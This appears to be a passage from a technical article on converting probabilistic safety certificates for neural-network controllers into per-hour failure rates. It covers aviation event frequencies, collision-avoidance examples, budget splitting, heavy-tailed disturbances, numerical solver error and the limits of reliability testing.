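The occurrence rate νᵢ can be harder to establish than the failure bound it multiplies. Both regulators publish frequencies that manufacturers may use without further justification. The FAA's list includes newer estimates from the Netherlands Aerospace Centre, a research institute, and some differ greatly from EASA's:

| Condition | EASA, per flight | Newer FAA estimate, per flight |
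|---|---|---|
| Flight condition that requires a stall warning | 10⁻² | 4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Stall | 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Tail wind above 10 knots at take-off or landing | 10⁻² | 3 × 10⁻³ |
| Go-around (an abandoned landing) | no accepted data | 7 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Take-off rejected at high speed | no accepted data | 7 × 10⁻⁶ |

EASA labels its two stall figures as assumptions. The choice of source affects the failure rate here more than most improvements to a proof could. If a neural controller that prevents stalls is certified to fail in at most 1% of the cases that require a warning, it fails at most 10⁻⁴ times per flight by EASA's figure and at most 4 × 10⁻⁸ times by the newer one, which is 2,500 times lower.

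No single factor converts the newer per-flight frequencies into per-hour frequencies. The FAA gives some of the figures in both units, and dividing the per-flight figure by the per-hour figure gives the implied mean flight length. This is 1.6 hours for stall warnings, 6.7 hours for exceeding the maximum operating speed, and 0.6 hours for the need to jettison fuel. Rounding can explain only a little of this spread, so the figures probably come from different fleets or periods. An engineer with a per-flight frequency should divide it by the mean flight length of the fleet in question.

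Some rates can be estimated by counting events in operating records. If 16 events occur in 16,000 hours, the estimated rate is one per 1,000 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly ±50%. If no events occur in T hours, the rate is below about 3/T with 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce at least one event in more than 95% of such records. Showing that a situation arises less than once per 1,000 hours therefore takes about 3,000 hours without an occurrence, if the rate is constant.

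### Collision avoidance, one encounter at a time

In aircraft collision avoidance, for example, a neural network can advise a pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close, and a reach-avoid analysis of the two aircraft can bound the probability of a collision during the encounter. Neither regulator's list includes a frequency for such encounters, so a manufacturer would have to propose one and support it with valid statistics or service experience. The numbers below are therefore assumptions to illustrate the calculation.

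Suppose that an aircraft has one encounter per 1,000 flight hours and that the collision probability is at most 0.01 from every state in the starting set. In 2% of encounters, the sensors detect the other aircraft so late that the encounter begins outside the starting set. The equipment is already out of order in 0.1% of encounters. Counting every collision that the guarantee does not exclude gives:

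- 0.001 × 0.98 × 0.01 = 9.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour for encounters inside the starting set;
- 0.001 × 0.02 = 2 × 10⁻⁵ per hour for late detections;
- 0.001 × 0.001 = 10⁻⁶ per hour for equipment that is out of order.

The total is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, and just over two thirds of it comes from encounters the certificate does not cover. Many of these encounters would end harmlessly, since two aircraft can miss each other without any advice. A separate estimate of the collision probability without the system would lower the last two figures.

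The first figure is also too high, because it is calculated as if every encounter began in the worst state of the starting set. Dividing the set into regions corrects this. If region j has its own failure bound qⱼ, and a share wⱼ of encounters begins there, the average failure probability is at most w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …. The bounds are still proven, and only the shares are estimated from data.

In the running example, the earlier certificate for reaching |x| ≤ 0.3 bounds the failure probability at 0.0078 from the edge of the starting set, |x| = 0.57, and at 0.0028 from any state with |x| ≤ 0.4. If 90% of demands begin within 0.4, the average failure probability per demand is at most 0.0033, less than half the worst-case bound.

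For collision avoidance the gap could be much wider, since a few seconds of extra warning can make an encounter easy to resolve. Suppose that 99% of the encounters in the starting set begin with ample warning and have a collision probability of at most 10⁻⁵, while the other 1% have the worst-case probability of 0.01. The average is at most 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, about 90 times lower than the worst case. The first figure in the list falls to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, but the total falls only to 2.1 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. Late detections now account for nearly all of the total, so better sensors would reduce the risk far more than a better certificate would.

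This gain depends on the shares being accurate for the airspace where the aircraft flies. If a busier route doubled the share of encounters with little warning, the average would nearly double, but the worst case would remain valid.

The encounter rate and the collision probability must also use the same definition of an encounter. Suppose that, per 1,000 flight hours, other aircraft come within five kilometres ten times, and within one kilometre on one of those occasions. If the collision probability is 0.01 per one-kilometre encounter, it is 0.001 per five-kilometre encounter. Either definition gives 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour when used for both quantities. Multiplying the one-kilometre rate by the five-kilometre probability gives 10⁻⁶, which is ten times too low, and multiplying the five-kilometre rate by the one-kilometre probability gives 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high.

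The failure rate needs a separate term for otherwise harmless passes, because a false alarm can steer an aircraft into danger. If such a pass occurs once per hour and the network turns it into a collision with probability 10⁻⁵, this adds 10⁻⁵ collisions per hour, about as much as the worst-case figure for real encounters inside the starting set. An analysis that starts only from aircraft on a collision course would miss these collisions.

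## Working back from a target rate to the guarantee it requires

A designer usually starts with the hourly target and needs to know what the certificate must prove. In a loop that runs continuously, nearly all the certified risk comes from the per-step term β, so β can be at most roughly the target divided by the number of steps in an hour. For a function that responds to occasional demands, the bound for one response, γ + βN, can be at most the target divided by the number of demands per hour.

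The table gives these limits for a loop with 10 steps per second, and for a function that receives one demand per 1,000 hours and responds for 100 steps. The last column divides the allowance for one response equally between its two terms.

| Target, failures per hour | Continuous loop: β | Rare demand: γ + 100β | Rare demand, equal split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.01 | γ = 0.005, β = 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
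| 10⁻⁷ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁴ | γ = 5 × 10⁻⁵, β = 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 10⁻⁹ | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 10⁻⁶ | γ = 5 × 10⁻⁷, β = 5 × 10⁻⁹ |

With the equal split, the rarely used function can have a β 180,000 times as large as the continuous loop's. The running example's certificate, with its bound of 0.0097 for 100 steps, gives 9.7 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour at one demand per 1,000 hours, just inside the first row. In continuous operation, the same certificate gives 1.9 per hour, 190,000 times too high. To close this gap, the designer would have to widen the safe limit, strengthen the control or reduce the disturbances. A better proof would not be enough, because the true rate is probably about 0.3 per hour.

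The required failure probability per input also depends on whether the target is stated per hour or per mission. Butler and Finelli start from a requirement of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission at 10 inputs per second, and obtain a failure probability of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input. That is a tenth of the value in the last row, because 10⁻⁹ per ten-hour mission is 10⁻¹⁰ per hour.

### Dividing the budget

The per-step term can't use the whole target, since the other sources of failure need a share. Suppose that a machine starts once every ten hours and has a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Let m be the probability that a start falls outside the starting set without anyone noticing, and d the number of times per hour that the machine leaves its certified conditions. If every unnoticed bad start and every departure counts as a failure, the requirement is

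36,000β + 0.1(γ + m) + d ≤ 10⁻⁷.

An equal division gives each of the four items 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour:

| Item | What its share allows |
|---|---|
| Per-step term | β up to 6.9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Initial term | γ up to 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Failed resets | One unnoticed bad start in 4 million |
| Time outside the certified conditions | One departure in 40 million hours |

An equal division is rarely best, because some items are much easier to reduce than others. In the running example, the certificate is exp(8.5(x² − L²)), where L is the safe limit. L has to be 1.74 if the per-step term takes the whole budget of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and 1.82 if it takes only a tenth. At that limit, the initial term contributes about 10⁻¹² per hour, which is negligible.

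A slightly wider safe limit therefore frees about 90% of the budget for resets and uncertified conditions, where improvements are harder to obtain. If 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour goes to uncertified conditions, and the machine is known to fail at most once per 1,000 hours in them, it can spend 0.005% of its time there, or about 26 minutes per year of continuous operation. If the failure rate in those conditions is unknown, every departure into them must be counted as a failure, and the same share allows only one departure in 20 million hours.

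### How the tail of the disturbance sets the answer

In the running example, the long-run probability that |x| ≥ L bounds the true exit rate, so we can use it to find the safe limit L that a target rate needs, regardless of the certificate. Targets of 10⁻⁵, 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ per hour need limits of about 1.45, 1.60 and 1.75. The last limit is 7.6 standard deviations of the state from zero. Proving 10⁻⁹ per hour with the exponential certificate requires a limit of 1.89.

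On these figures, raising the safe limit by only 0.15 makes the loop 100 times safer. This result depends on the Gaussian model. Under that model, the state most often reaches 1.75 through a run of kicks in the same direction. The last is typically about 3.3 standard deviations, and each earlier one is 10% smaller than the one after it. Kicks of this size are common enough to appear in a modest data set. The probability of failure is tiny because so many of them have to occur in a row in the same direction, and because the model makes it almost impossible for a single kick to be large enough to cause failure.

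Small changes to the model show how much rests on those two features. The table gives the factor by which each change multiplies the failure rate:

| Change to the disturbance | Safe limit 1 | Safe limit 1.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation 5% larger | 2.5 | 16 |
| Correlation of 0.1 between successive steps | 5 | 130 |
| Student's t-distribution, same standard deviation | at least 5 | at least 10⁸ |
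| One step in a million has a standard deviation ten times as large | about 1 | at least 3 × 10⁶ |

The first two rows compare long-run probabilities of being unsafe. The other two compare the new failure rate with the upper limit under the Gaussian model.

The third row uses a t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, whose tail falls as a power of the distance instead of exponentially. The calculation for a safe limit of 1.75 is short:

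1. A standard t-variable T with five degrees of freedom exceeds a large value t in size with probability of about 19/t⁵.
2. Multiplying T by 0.775 gives it a standard deviation of 1, like the original disturbance.
3. From x = 0, one kick has to exceed 17.5 standard deviations to reach the limit. This corresponds to |T| ≥ 22.6 and has a probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶.
4. From every other safe state the probability is higher, because the disturbance is symmetric with a single peak. The failure rate is therefore at least 36,000 × 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.11 per hour.

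A loop designed for one failure in a billion hours would fail about once every nine hours, or more often. Meeting a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with this disturbance would require a safe limit of about 72.

The certificate also stops working under the t-distribution, because the expected next value of exp(8.5(x² − L²)) is infinite unless the function is capped at 1 outside the safe set. An uncapped polynomial certificate can have degree at most 4, because higher moments of the disturbance don't exist. Mazouz and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the disturbance has a closed-form moment generating function, which the t-distribution lacks.

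A few thousand samples would reveal this error, because about 1.2% of the t-distributed kicks exceed three standard deviations, compared with 0.27% under the Gaussian model. The rare large gusts in the last row are harder to detect. They occur once every 28 hours on average, so a recording of 100,000 steps, nearly three hours, has a 90% chance of containing none. Yet they cause at least 0.0029 failures per hour, about three million times the target.

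Butler and Finelli warn of the same danger in software reliability models. They see little reason to believe that a model accurate at moderate failure rates is also accurate at extremely low ones.

### Solver tolerances and rounding

A per-step term of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ is also smaller than the numerical error that many solvers allow. Tools that search for polynomial certificates turn the conditions into a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices, and solve it numerically. A typical solver stops once the constraints hold to within about 10⁻⁸. If the certificate's expected rise exceeds the reported β by 10⁻⁸, the hourly bound grows by 36,000 × 10⁻⁸, or 3.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is 360,000 times a target of 10⁻⁹.

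Ordinary rounding can exhaust the allowance. Double-precision arithmetic has a relative error of up to 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶ per operation. Cao and colleagues restricted their polynomial coefficients to between −100 and 100 for numerical stability. Rounding a term of size 100 can introduce an error of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁴, so three such errors could exceed the permitted β. This did not matter for their comparison, where the highest success probability they tried to certify was 0.90.

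Published bounds often have too few digits to show that a strict target is met. Mazouz and colleagues give theirs to two decimals, and several appear as 1.0. A bound that rounds to 1.00 allows a failure probability of up to 0.005, which at one demand per 1,000 hours is 5 × 10⁻⁶ failures per hour.

Validated arithmetic exposes such errors. Interval arithmetic stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards, so the true value stays between them. Another approach converts the solver's answer to fractions and checks the conditions exactly. With either method, adding the largest possible violation to β can turn an approximate certificate into a proof. Neither method reduces the violation, so a strict target also needs a higher-precision solver. Mazouz and colleagues also mention solvers that check logical formulas over real numbers. These are numerically sound but scale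 poorly, and for some kinds of nonlinear formula no algorithm can always give an answer.

A logarithmic scale can avoid much of the problem. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) trains a network to represent the logarithm of a reach-avoid certificate. In the paper's scaling, an ordinary certificate is at most 1 on the starting set and at least 1/(1 − p) on the unsafe set, where p is the success probability. For p = 0.999999, a network representing the certificate itself has to rise from 1 to a million, while one representing its logarithm has to rise only from 0 to 13.8.

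This matters because their verifier checks the network on a grid of points and uses a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how steeply a function can change, to cover the states in between. A steeper certificate needs a finer grid. In their example for p = 0.9999, the logarithmic condition allows a grid more than 60 times as coarse in each dimension, which means at least 3,600 times fewer points with two state variables. They also calculate tighter Lipschitz constants by weighting each neuron according to its effect on the output.

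With both improvements, they certified 0.999999 on four two-dimensional problems, in average times of 42 to 175 seconds. Their baseline, which used neither, reached 0.999 on the easiest problem, 0.8 on two others and nothing on the fourth. The learned logarithms took values between −20 and 75. The method certified 0.999999 for one three-dimensional system but only 0.9999 for another. On a four-dimensional system, it certified up to 0.9999 within 90 minutes, and only in five of ten attempts.

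A function with one demand per 1,000 hours needs a failure bound of 10⁻⁶ per response to meet a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a task that begins 360 times an hour, the same bound gives only 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ per hour. Badings and colleagues also assume bounded disturbances, so under Gaussian noise their bound needs the same correction as one from any other truncated model.

The running example shows why logarithms also help with a continuous loop. At a safe limit of 1.89, the certificate rises from 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ at x = 0 to 1 at the limit, while its logarithm rises from −30 to 0. Suppose the verifier's figure for the change in the logarithm is off by up to 0.001 per step. Near zero, where the certificate is tiny, the resulting absolute error in the certificate is tiny too. The error is larger near the limit, but there the certificate falls by almost half per step on average. Allowing for the error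 everywhere raises β by only about 4%, whereas an absolute error of 0.001 in the certificate itself would make the bound useless.

### What testing can confirm

Even a proof with no numerical error depends on its model, so an engineer may want to confirm the rate by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a constant failure rate is at most r per hour takes about 3/r hours of testing without a failure. For one machine running continuously, that is 300,000 hours (about 34 years) for a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, 30 million hours (about 3,400 years) for 10⁻⁷, and 3 billion hours (about 340,000 years) for 10⁻⁹.

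A short record without failures can't support a long-range prediction. Suppose an engineer initially considers all values of the hourly failure rate r equally likely. After T hours without failure, the probability density of r is Te^(−rT). The chance of surviving another T hours is the average of e^(−rT) over this density, which is one half. Unless the engineer has other evidence, a year without failure justifies no more than even odds of surviving the next year.

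Butler and Finelli conclude that testing cannot establish the failure rates required of life-critical software. One workaround they consider is to repair faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. In one program from an earlier experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. Extrapolating this trend, they find that 23 faults would have to be removed before the program met a limit of 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input, and that finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years.

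Redundancy shifts the difficulty to the assumption that the versions' errors are independent. Three versions of a program that vote once per second, each with a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per vote, would fail together about 10⁻⁸ times per hour if their errors were independent. Without independence, Butler and Finelli put the possible range at zero to about 0.01 per hour. Feasible testing can't settle which rate applies, because if the versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing would most likely show no joint failure.

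Rarely used functions are much easier to test, because the tester doesn't have to wait for real demands. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system with a failure rate of 10⁻¹⁰ per hour and one input per month would show its first failure after an average of 16 days of testing, at 0.1 seconds per input. For the function in the first table, a target of 10⁻⁹ per hour allows a failure probability of 10⁻⁶ per response. Confirming that takes 3 million responses without failure. At ten seconds each, this is about 347 days, or about eight hours in a simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time. However, the simulator tests the controller against modelled disturbances, and real demands may differ.

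Another reply is that some probabilities can be calculated instead of measured. In *Software reliability (or whatever you would prefer to call it)*, Broster claims that a reliable calculation can put the probability of a computation missing its deadline well below 10⁻⁹ per hour. He was writing to a mailing list as general manager of a company that sells verification tools. The argument is sound when the designer knows the source of randomness, as with a random-number generator, but wind and sensor errors don't come with a known distribution.

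A certificate also replaces a test of the whole loop with tests of its components, some of which are easy. About 800 independent samples, or 80 seconds of data, determine the standard deviation of a Gaussian disturbance to within 5%. But the rare gusts in the earlier table would have to occur less than once in 80 million hours to keep the failure rate below 10⁻⁹ at a limit of 1.75. Confirming that would take 240 million hours of observation without such a gust. Weather archives and records from other machines can supply some of those hours, since the wind doesn't depend on which controller is used.

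Butler and Finelli see a choice between accepting less demanding reliability requirements and giving up experimental quantification, and they find neither appealing. Ladkin (2005) recommends giving up claims of extremely low dangerous-failure rates that nobody can demonstrate. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler argue that a reliability analysis is tractable only if the model includes few interacting components and their failures affect each other in simple ways. A control-loop designer could apply this by adding a simple backup controller with a wide safety margin, so that the strictest part of the claim doesn't rest on the neural network.

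### A complete rate statement

A usable statement gives the sampling period, starting set, γ and β, disturbance model, reset condition, exposure and confidence. For the running example, a complete statement is:

The loop x(k+1) = 0.9x(k) + 0.1w(k) has a control step every 0.1 seconds and independent standard normal disturbances w(k), and it fails when it reaches |x| ≥ 1. It fails at most 1.9 times per operating hour on average, provided that it runs continuously with at most one planned start per hour and that every start, including a restart after a failure, begins within |x| ≤ 0.57. This bound follows from γ = 0.0045 per start and β = 5.2 × 10⁻⁵ per step. It has no confidence parameter because the proof uses no sampled data, and it does not cover any time when the disturbances do not follow this model.
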